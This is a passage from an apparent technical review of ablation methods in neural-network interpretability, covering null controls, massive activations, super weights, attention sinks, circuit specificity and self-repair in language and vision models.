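| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

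The last column uses the correct class's rank when the model sorts all 1,000 classes by score. Measured by accuracy, MambaVision's shares are comparable to Swin-T's, although the figure for MambaVision-B is indistinguishable from noise. The adjusted results therefore show that MambaVision is unusually robust to losing any one block, not that its blocks hold unusually little content.

The share for DeiT-Small needs careful interpretation because *C* is squared, so a layer adds to the total whether the real ablation or the null does more damage. In the first layer, the real ablation caused a loss of 1.4 points and the shuffled null a loss of 10.1, and this layer supplies about three-quarters of the total of *C*². Without it, the published figures for the other layers give a share of about 0.46. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that shuffling may be especially harsh in this layer. The same objection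 applies only weakly to MambaVision-T, where the two kinds of null gave similar results.

A positive content effect is also modest evidence. The null matches the real change in size and place but not in direction, so a component will show a content effect whenever later layers are more sensitive to the real change's direction than to a random one. This can happen whether the component computes something there or relays a result, so the null tests premise 2 but not premise 5.

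The answer can also depend on the images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to 10,000 images, removing the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its null, compared with 0.1 points more on clean images. The content of some components may matter mainly on inputs that a standard dataset lacks.

### Removing several blocks together

Kousar and Zia's group ablations show that the blocks' content matters, despite the near-zero result for single blocks. Removing MambaVision-T's six attention blocks one at a time caused losses totaling 2.96 points, while removing all six together caused a loss of 20.58. Across the three model sizes and both types of block, removing a whole type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block losses.

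Several meaningless disturbances might also do more damage together than separately, particularly if they push the residual stream in similar directions. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all the blocks in each stage of the network, which preserved the alignment between their changes. These group nulls did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the single-block nulls added together. For the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T, the group null did 7.81 points of damage, so 12.77 points of the real damage depended on what the blocks had computed.

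This control removed the apparent content effect for most pairs of neighbouring blocks. Only one of the four most strongly interacting pairs of attention blocks showed significantly more joint damage than its aligned null predicted. The evidence for shared content is therefore strong for whole groups but weak for pairs. The evidence also does not show that attention matters more than Mamba, because the Mamba blocks always come first within each stage of MambaVision, so block type and depth vary together.

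### Comparing with other components

A size-matched null changes the content of a disturbance but not its location. Another kind of control disturbs a different component of the same type. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used this second control to study whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on whatever caused the answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with an added cue, a sentence in which an expert recommends a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

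Eftekharizadeh intervened on components one at a time to find those responsible for a cue's effect, ranked them, and compared the highest-ranked ones with random components of the same type from the same layers. In an early experiment with a different form of cue, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. This was 2.85 times as much as the matched random components, which must therefore have recovered about a third of the effect.

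That advantage depended on how Eftekharizadeh measured the effect. When the score covered the full sequence, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. A large effect on this measure was very weak evidence that a component had anything to do with the cue, because many components affect text production in general and a full-sequence score can register this. The experiment used only 35 prompts, but it shows why a percentage such as 91% means little without the results for comparable components.

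Eftekharizadeh also found that a random control can be too lenient. In the model with the largest effect, intervening on a direction fitted to represent the cue had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, with edits of comparable size. A shuffled null could be too lenient for the same reason. An ablation may do more damage than a random change even when most of its effect comes from something other than the information the researcher is studying.

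### A few numbers that a whole model needs

Language models can depend to an extreme degree on a small part. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the residual stream, the massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces roughly 40,000 activations at one layer, and at most four of them are massive. These occur in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,500, while a typical activation is 0.2 in size.

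Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such activations to individual weights. In the original Llama-7B, one weight in an early MLP block, which they call the super weight, multiplies an already large value, producing a massive activation. The table shows the results of both teams' interventions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The two teams averaged accuracy over different sets of tasks.

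| Intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-7B, intact | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.14% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.09% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.22% |

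Both teams included controls, but neither control matched the size of the disturbance. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of typical activations and saw no loss of performance. Zeroing a typical activation changes it by about 0.2, while zeroing a massive one can change it by 2,500. Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, but this may not have changed the activations as much as removing the super weight did. These comparisons show that the model depends on a few particular numbers, but a different change of the same size might do as much harm.

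Setting the activations to their means is more informative because it does almost no damage. The always-on unit *g* in the toy network showed the same pattern. Massive activations therefore look like an enabling condition, and Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise describe them as fixed bias terms, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

A constant matters so much partly because of normalisation. Suppose that a token's vector has one entry of 2,000 and 4,000 entries of 0.2. Its length is almost exactly 2,000, so dividing by the length leaves the small entries close to zero. If a researcher zeroes the large entry, the length falls to about 12.6, and each small entry becomes about 158 times larger after normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical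 vectors, which later layers can use as a fixed reference. Zeroing a token's few massive activations therefore changes the whole reference vector.

The same ablation can also break different things in different models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed the three channels with massive activations at zero or at their median throughout the network. Prediction loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in a Pythia model and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B, while fixing random channels raised it by at most 0.18. In Llama, the average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it hardly changed, going from 0.547 to 0.550, so losing that attention cannot explain the damage there. The experiment used only eight sequences, but the differences are large.

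### Whether massive activations have a function

A trained model may depend on massive activations even if a model built differently would never need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with extra constants in its attention heads. It performed as well as the standard model without developing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity barely changed (10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard design). They conclude that massive activations are largely a by-product of the architecture.

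*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports evidence for the opposite view. The researchers added a protected channel to models with 160 and 290 million parameters, and the models had to read their answers from it. If massive activations were a by-product of the residual stream being used for too many purposes, the change should have removed them. They reappeared in the protected channel, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that they have a function.

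The two results are compatible if the network needs a constant reference and massive activations are just one way to provide it. The experiment with extra constants supports this most directly, because it supplied the constant another way and the massive activations disappeared. This need for a constant would also explain why zeroing massive activations is catastrophic in a trained model, where later layers have learned to rely on them to provide it.

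The super weight is harder to classify as a mechanism or a bottleneck. A weight is the same for every input, so it cannot carry information about the text, but it can scale a value that does. Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the weight also acts in other ways. They found that removing the weight makes common words and punctuation more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

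Yu and colleagues say that super weights suppress common words. The result of removing one fits a less specific explanation equally well, since a model that can no longer use the context may fall back on words that are common in any text. Removal therefore does not show whether the weight suppresses common words or the model needs it to use the context.

Later work confirms the dependence but narrows its scope. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. The apparent damage also depended on the measure. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only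 from 73.3% to 60.5%.

They also tested whether training such weights is a good way to teach a model something new. Training only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix raised it from 61% to 64%. This is limited evidence about super weights themselves, because Yu and colleagues had listed only two in that model. But it suggests that the weights whose removal does the most damage are not necessarily the ones a researcher can usefully adjust to change a network's behaviour.

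A super weight is also only one step in a causal process. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to one MLP block controls whether massive activations appear. Interfering with the channel, the weight or the activation might therefore cause a similar collapse, and the size of the collapse would not show what each contributes.

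### Attention sinks

The tokens that carry massive activations usually attract a large share of the model's attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token holds useful information for it. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop a deep network from mixing its tokens until they are hard to tell apart.

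Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and makes a large change to the residual stream. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose contribution is so small that the head does almost nothing. They also found that the effect of changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens when they removed the special token that normally begins the text.

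In a small model trained with a fixed starting token always first, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 and cut the share of attention heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05%. A model trained without a fixed starting token had a loss of 2.70 and formed sinks at whatever token came first. The need for a particular token thus comes from how a model was trained.

The rise to 7.56 does not show that over-mixing caused the damage. The model had never learned to process text without its starting token, and the token may have provided other things that later layers depended on. Comparisons between trained models are better evidence for the over-mixing explanation. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on very short texts, where there is less to mix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks largely disappear, with little effect on perplexity, if each head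 has another way to do nothing: a gate that can reduce its output depending on the current token.

Other researchers think sinks play a more active role. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks steer some heads towards nearby words. According to recent work described in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process images and text carries global information that shapes the output. Replacing the sink's entire contribution with its average would help to decide between these accounts. This should do little harm if the sink only gives heads somewhere to attend, but performance should fall if the sink carries information about the particular image.

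An attention sink that makes the same contribution to every text is an enabling condition if the claim is about how a model works out that winter is cold, but it is part of the mechanism if the claim is about how a head avoids changing the residual stream when it has nothing to add.

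## Whether the damage is specific to one behaviour

Premise 4 is that the component's contribution is specific to the behaviour under study. A size-matched null does not test this. If every task depends on what an MLP block computes, removing the block will do more damage than a meaningless change of the same size, whichever task the researcher measures. To test premise 4, the researcher has to measure what the same ablation does to other behaviours.

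### Single and double dissociations

*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) gives the standard definitions from lesion research. A dissociation occurs when damage to one brain area impairs function A but not function B. If damage to a different area impairs B but not A, the two cases together form a double dissociation.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) discusses a well-known example from reading disorders. One patient, KT, read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists inferred that the brain has one module for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules.

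A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because one task may be more fragile than the other. Bullinaria trained a small network on regular and irregular mappings and then removed connections at random. Irregular items failed before regular items of the same frequency, even though the same connections handled both. In general, what the network had learned earlier survived more damage.

The table uses invented numbers to show how to tell these cases apart. Each number is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after a researcher removes the circuit for addition or the one for the name task (IOI).

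| Pattern | Circuit removed | Drop on addition | Drop on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specific circuits | Addition | 60 | 5 |
| | IOI | 4 | 55 |
| A general bottleneck in both circuits | Addition | 60 | 54 |
| | IOI | 58 | 55 |
| One fragile task | Addition | 60 | 5 |
| | IOI | 58 | 6 |

Removing the addition circuit causes the same drops on the two tasks in the first pattern as in the last, so a researcher who ran only that test would call the circuit specific in both cases. Comparing the two circuits' effects on the same task avoids this mistake, because the task's fragility then affects both numbers. In the first pattern, removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60, and removing the other circuit lowers it by 4. In the last pattern, the drops are 60 and 58.

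This comparison also rules out a single shared resource as the explanation. If both ablations only reduced one resource, and performance on each task never improved as that resource shrank, the ablation that removed more of it would do at least as much damage as the other on both tasks. In the first pattern, each ablation does more damage than the other on one task, so there must be more than one resource.

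A double dissociation does not show that each task has its own module. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning and has no separable components. According to Bullinaria, removing connections from the letter units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which refine a rough pattern of meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Both sets of connections help process both kinds of word, but concrete words rely more on the clean-up units because they have more features of meaning. Bullinaria regards the remaining disagreement with Plaut as one about what to call a module. The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations are not a reliable general way to find modules, although even a single dissociation can rule out models that cannot reproduce it.

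### Removing the circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared circuits this way across six tasks and five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard science questions.

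For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each component mattered and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both based on the network's gradients.

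They then set a task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Since removing that many components might harm any task, they compared the result with removing a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 100% intact, 80% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. A second formula measures specificity. For a task *A*,

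specificity gap = drop on *A* without *A*'s circuit − average drop on *A* without each other task's circuit

In the invented table, the gap for addition is 56 points when circuits are specific and 2 points in the other two patterns. The next table gives the actual results. "Reuse" is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average gap, zero ablation (points) | Average gap, mean ablation (points) |
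|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The first row shows the risk of relying on ablation alone. A task lost almost as much accuracy when Li and Subramani removed a different task's circuit as when they removed its own. Yet the same heads and blocks recurred from one example to the next, and removing them did far more damage than removing a random set, both of which would normally count as evidence for a circuit. Shared components explain much of the damage across tasks. Li and Subramani also kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then compared the circuits of two tasks at a time. Removing the components that the two circuits shared did the most damage on every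 task except addition. When they removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the other one, addition lost an average of 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across the examples of a task. The main exceptions were in necessity, which was low for Boolean logic with both kinds of component. This may be because the models were only 57–88% accurate on a task with two possible answers, so accuracy had little room to fall. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change IOI accuracy at all.

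A further experiment by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few recognisable parts. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing the most important features for each example instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Searching for components that are always important can therefore favour those that provide general support over those that determine the answer.

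The mean-ablation check makes one kind of bottleneck less likely. Li and Subramani replaced each component's activation with its average over altered prompts from the tested task, which leaves a constant contribution intact, as with *g* in the toy network. The average necessity of the head-and-block circuits was slightly higher with means than with zeros, so the loss of constant contributions cannot explain most of the damage.

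### How the size of a circuit affects specificity

The small gaps partly reflect how much of the network the researchers removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks share at least 22, so two such circuits could hardly have different effects. Only two blocks remained outside the circuit, so the random set cannot have matched the circuit's mix of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks, and the circuits for the other tasks included roughly 16 to 21. If removing either of two circuits leaves a model close to guessing, the gap will be small regardless of what the circuits do.

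Results for other circuit sizes also suggest that specificity depends partly on how much is removed. When Li and Subramani included only the top 1% of heads and blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they included the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the average gap for EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. The neuron circuits in the main comparison were also a much smaller share of the model, averaging 2,242 of 239,616 neurons (less than 1%) in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons may well be more specific than whole blocks, but the comparison also changes how much of the model is removed.

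*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Removing a core of shared parameters made a model worse at predicting activity in the human brain, but also extremely bad at predicting text. The paper recommends removing different amounts and comparing ablations that do equal damage to general language modelling. For the six tasks, this would mean shrinking each circuit until its removal raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, then comparing the damage to each task.

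Overlap also occurs among attention heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, which is halting and short of grammatical words, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but often makes little sense. Across 13 pairs of searches, the two sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. When removing a head made the answers more like one kind of aphasia, it usually made them more like the other too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. Both measures may partly reflect general damage.

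The results differ when a network is divided into connections. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) identified a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models, made up of the 2.5% of connections most important to that task. They kept the circuit for one task, gave every other connection its value on an altered prompt, and measured how well the model did a second task. Circuits for arithmetic generally failed at grammar and vocabulary tasks, and vice versa. The circuits depended more on what the model had to do than on how the problem was worded. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" used similar circuits, while spelling out the expression used a different one.

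*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also tests each circuit on other tasks, and reports a related separation between tasks that test linguistic form and tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for different linguistic form tasks hardly overlapped either, so there was no sign of a single language network like the one in the human brain.

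These findings are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, because two tasks may use different connections through the same block, in which case removing the block damages both. Kisako and colleagues add that a few influential connections may serve several tasks, so a small overlap between circuits does not prove that the tasks are independent.

### Shared components that perform an operation

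Low specificity does not show that a component is a bottleneck either. Many tasks may need the same operation, so ablating the component that performs it would impair all of them. A processor's adder is a mechanism for addition, even though almost every program depends on it.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best case for this objection. It compares IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. In GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. Some of the shared heads detect a repeated word. Others are mover heads, which copy a name into the output in IOI and a colour in Colored Objects.

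The model chose the right colour in Colored Objects only 49.6% of the time. Some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in IOI were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, so they did not help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from their roles in IOI. This is much better evidence of a shared operation than the overlap alone, because they used a claim about what the heads do in one task to improve accuracy on another.

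Li and Subramani raise the same objection to their own work. They suggest that training may favour reusable parts, and that a shared core would then be worth studying in its own right. But they also point out that their circuits overlapped even for tasks as different as addition and science questions, so overlap cannot by itself show that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this. They compared only attention heads, and they note that the circuit for another task, choosing a later year, shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Overlap between heads may therefore be more informative than overlap between MLP blocks, which are a small fraction of a model's components but appear in large numbers in every task's circuit.

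In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six of Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The three heads differ considerably:

- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the token that begins the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. It behaves as an attention sink.
- Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to whatever the task is about. In addition it gives 34% to the digits, and in IOI it gives 47% to the names.
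- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the two. On multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

The first head may be an enabling condition, while the second may retrieve the relevant items for several tasks. Both have low specificity because all six tasks depend on them. Attention patterns alone do not show what either head does, and Li and Subramani left the 14 MLP blocks for later work. So nobody yet knows how much of the shared core consists of mechanisms.

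To meet this objection, premise 4 should require a contribution to be specific to the tasks that need the proposed operation, rather than to a single task. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation first, then deriving from it what an intervention should and should not change. If a mover head copies a chosen word from the prompt, ablating it should impair IOI and Colored Objects but have little effect on addition, where the answer does not appear in the prompt. Damage to both copying tasks would then support the claim, even though it would lower the head's score on a measure that treats them as unrelated.

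### Damage confined to one behaviour

High specificity does not rule out a bottleneck, because ablating a bottleneck can also damage just one behaviour. Suppose the toy network's unit *g* were 1 whenever the network multiplied two inputs and 0 on all its other tasks. Setting *g* to zero would then prevent multiplication and leave the other tasks intact, although *g* does none of the multiplying. Ablating the relay *r* would be just as specific if no other task used it.

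Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the problem in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

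| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |

Disabling the remaining transistors, a little under half, made no difference to any of the games. Transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none has the function of running a particular game. Yet specificity alone would make the 186 in the last row the best candidates for game-specific mechanisms. If disabling one stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the two would form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specificity "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not generalise to other games.

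Disabling a transistor could easily affect only one game because of how the games use the processor. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction before drawing its first frame, disabling a transistor needed for that instruction will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game might use the same instruction, and the transistor would then no longer look specific to Donkey Kong. Similarly, six tasks are a tiny sample of what a language model can do, so a head that affects only one of them may affect many others that nobody has tested.

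Forcing a transistor to stay on also differs from removing it. It sends a false signal to the rest of the processor, so in the terms used for neural networks it is closer to spoofing than to deletion. Some of the 1,946 transistors that stopped a game might have done so because of this false signal. The main conclusion does not depend on this, since it comes from comparing the results with the chip's known design.

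A processor also differs from a trained network in many ways. Jonas and Kording accept that large brains are far more functionally specialised than the chip they studied, and components of a language model might likewise specialise in a task during training. Their example shows only that ablating a component can damage one behaviour even when the component has no function specific to that behaviour.

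"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the experimenters could have controlled which code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat a single mathematical operation. Disabling part of the adder should disrupt all programs that add, and only those, whichever game they come from.

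## Self-repair and important components with small effects

A component can be important even if ablating it has only a small effect, because other components may make up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect. The first clear case came from the name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

### Backup heads

Several kinds of head in the IOI circuit had more than one copy, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. Because the model still performed almost as well, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, this time with the name movers removed, and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

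In the intact network, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subject of each clause.

Later measurements confirm the compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been offsetting part of the loss. Removing a backup from the intact network also has little effect. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make both the name movers and their backups look unimportant.

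A circuit can also pass the usual tests without including the backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without them, and it matched the full model's performance about as closely as their main circuit did. But when they removed the same heads from both the small circuit and the full model, the full model often kept working when the small circuit did not. They therefore proposed a criterion called completeness, which requires a circuit and the full model to respond similarly to the same removals. Their main circuit met it for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

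### Repair after removing a whole layer

McGrath and colleagues studied a larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block with its output on another prompt. They used 15 alternative prompts each time because the effect of a single replacement varied a lot. They compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

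Removing a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they normally read from it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. Later layers reduced the damage in two ways:

- **A later attention layer contributed more.** When the researchers replaced attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top answer's logit by more than before. Other attention layers hardly changed.
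- **Late MLP blocks suppressed the answer less.** In the intact network, many of these blocks lower the logit of the top answer. They lowered it by less once an attention layer that promoted the answer was gone.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that added 1.0 to the logit directly would therefore have a total effect of only about 0.3. The size of the direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks.

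Wang and colleagues had suggested that training with dropout causes a network to develop backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

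Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a large collection of training data, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used resample ablation and calculated self-repair, the gap between the total and direct effects, as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

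where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect does, self-repair is negative, which Rushing and Nanda interpret as later components breaking down without the head's output.

The formula gives only the net effect of all downstream changes, so a low value does not show that later components did nothing. Suppose that a later head contributes 0.4 less because it can no longer read the ablated head's output, while a backup contributes 0.4 more. These changes cancel, and the formula gives zero self-repair.

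Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. But the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Some heads in Pythia-410M that were clearly repaired on average were hardly repaired on many tokens. On other tokens, the repair exceeded the head's lost direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablation.

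### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention heads and the MLP block in each layer run in parallel, so no component comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation could have offset their loss.

Let *S* be the normalisation factor in the intact run and *S*′ the factor after the ablation. Everything that remains in the residual stream was originally divided by *S* and is now divided by *S*′, so its contribution to the logit is multiplied by *S*/*S*′. The new logit is therefore (*S*/*S*′) · (logit + ΔDE), where ΔDE uses the original factor. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

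Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablation removes 0.5 of direct effect, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The head contributed 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.21. By the definition above, the remaining 0.29 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

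The ratio is usually above 1 because a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. Removing its output makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what is left. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

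Zeroing a helpful head can even make it look harmful. If the ratio in the example above were 1.05, zeroing the head would raise the logit by 0.225, although the head had been adding 0.5 to it. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Without this limit, tokens on which the head had a small direct effect produced extreme values.

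More recent studies attribute less of the repair to normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backup heads in the IOI task kept about 80% of their increase in importance when researchers held the normalisation factors fixed.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's own logit, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used the gap between the logits of right and wrong answers, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* used changes in the model's whole output distribution. Rescaling multiplies logits and the gaps between them by the same factor, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56. In this formula, rescaling therefore cannot change which token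 ranks first, whereas a backup head can, because it adds to one token's logit and not to another's.

### Suppression that stops when its target disappears

Another kind of self-repair comes from components that counteract earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later component that reads its output and subtracts 0.7*x*. They call the subtraction erasure. If *x* is 1, the two together add 0.3. Zeroing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, which they call anti-erasure in this case.

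The figure of 0.3 correctly describes how much the logit depends on the earlier component, but it understates how strongly the component itself promotes the token, for which the right figure is 1.

Anti-erasure explains why late MLP blocks suppressed the answer less in the Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons in the last MLP block of several models. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired the most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When the researchers ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

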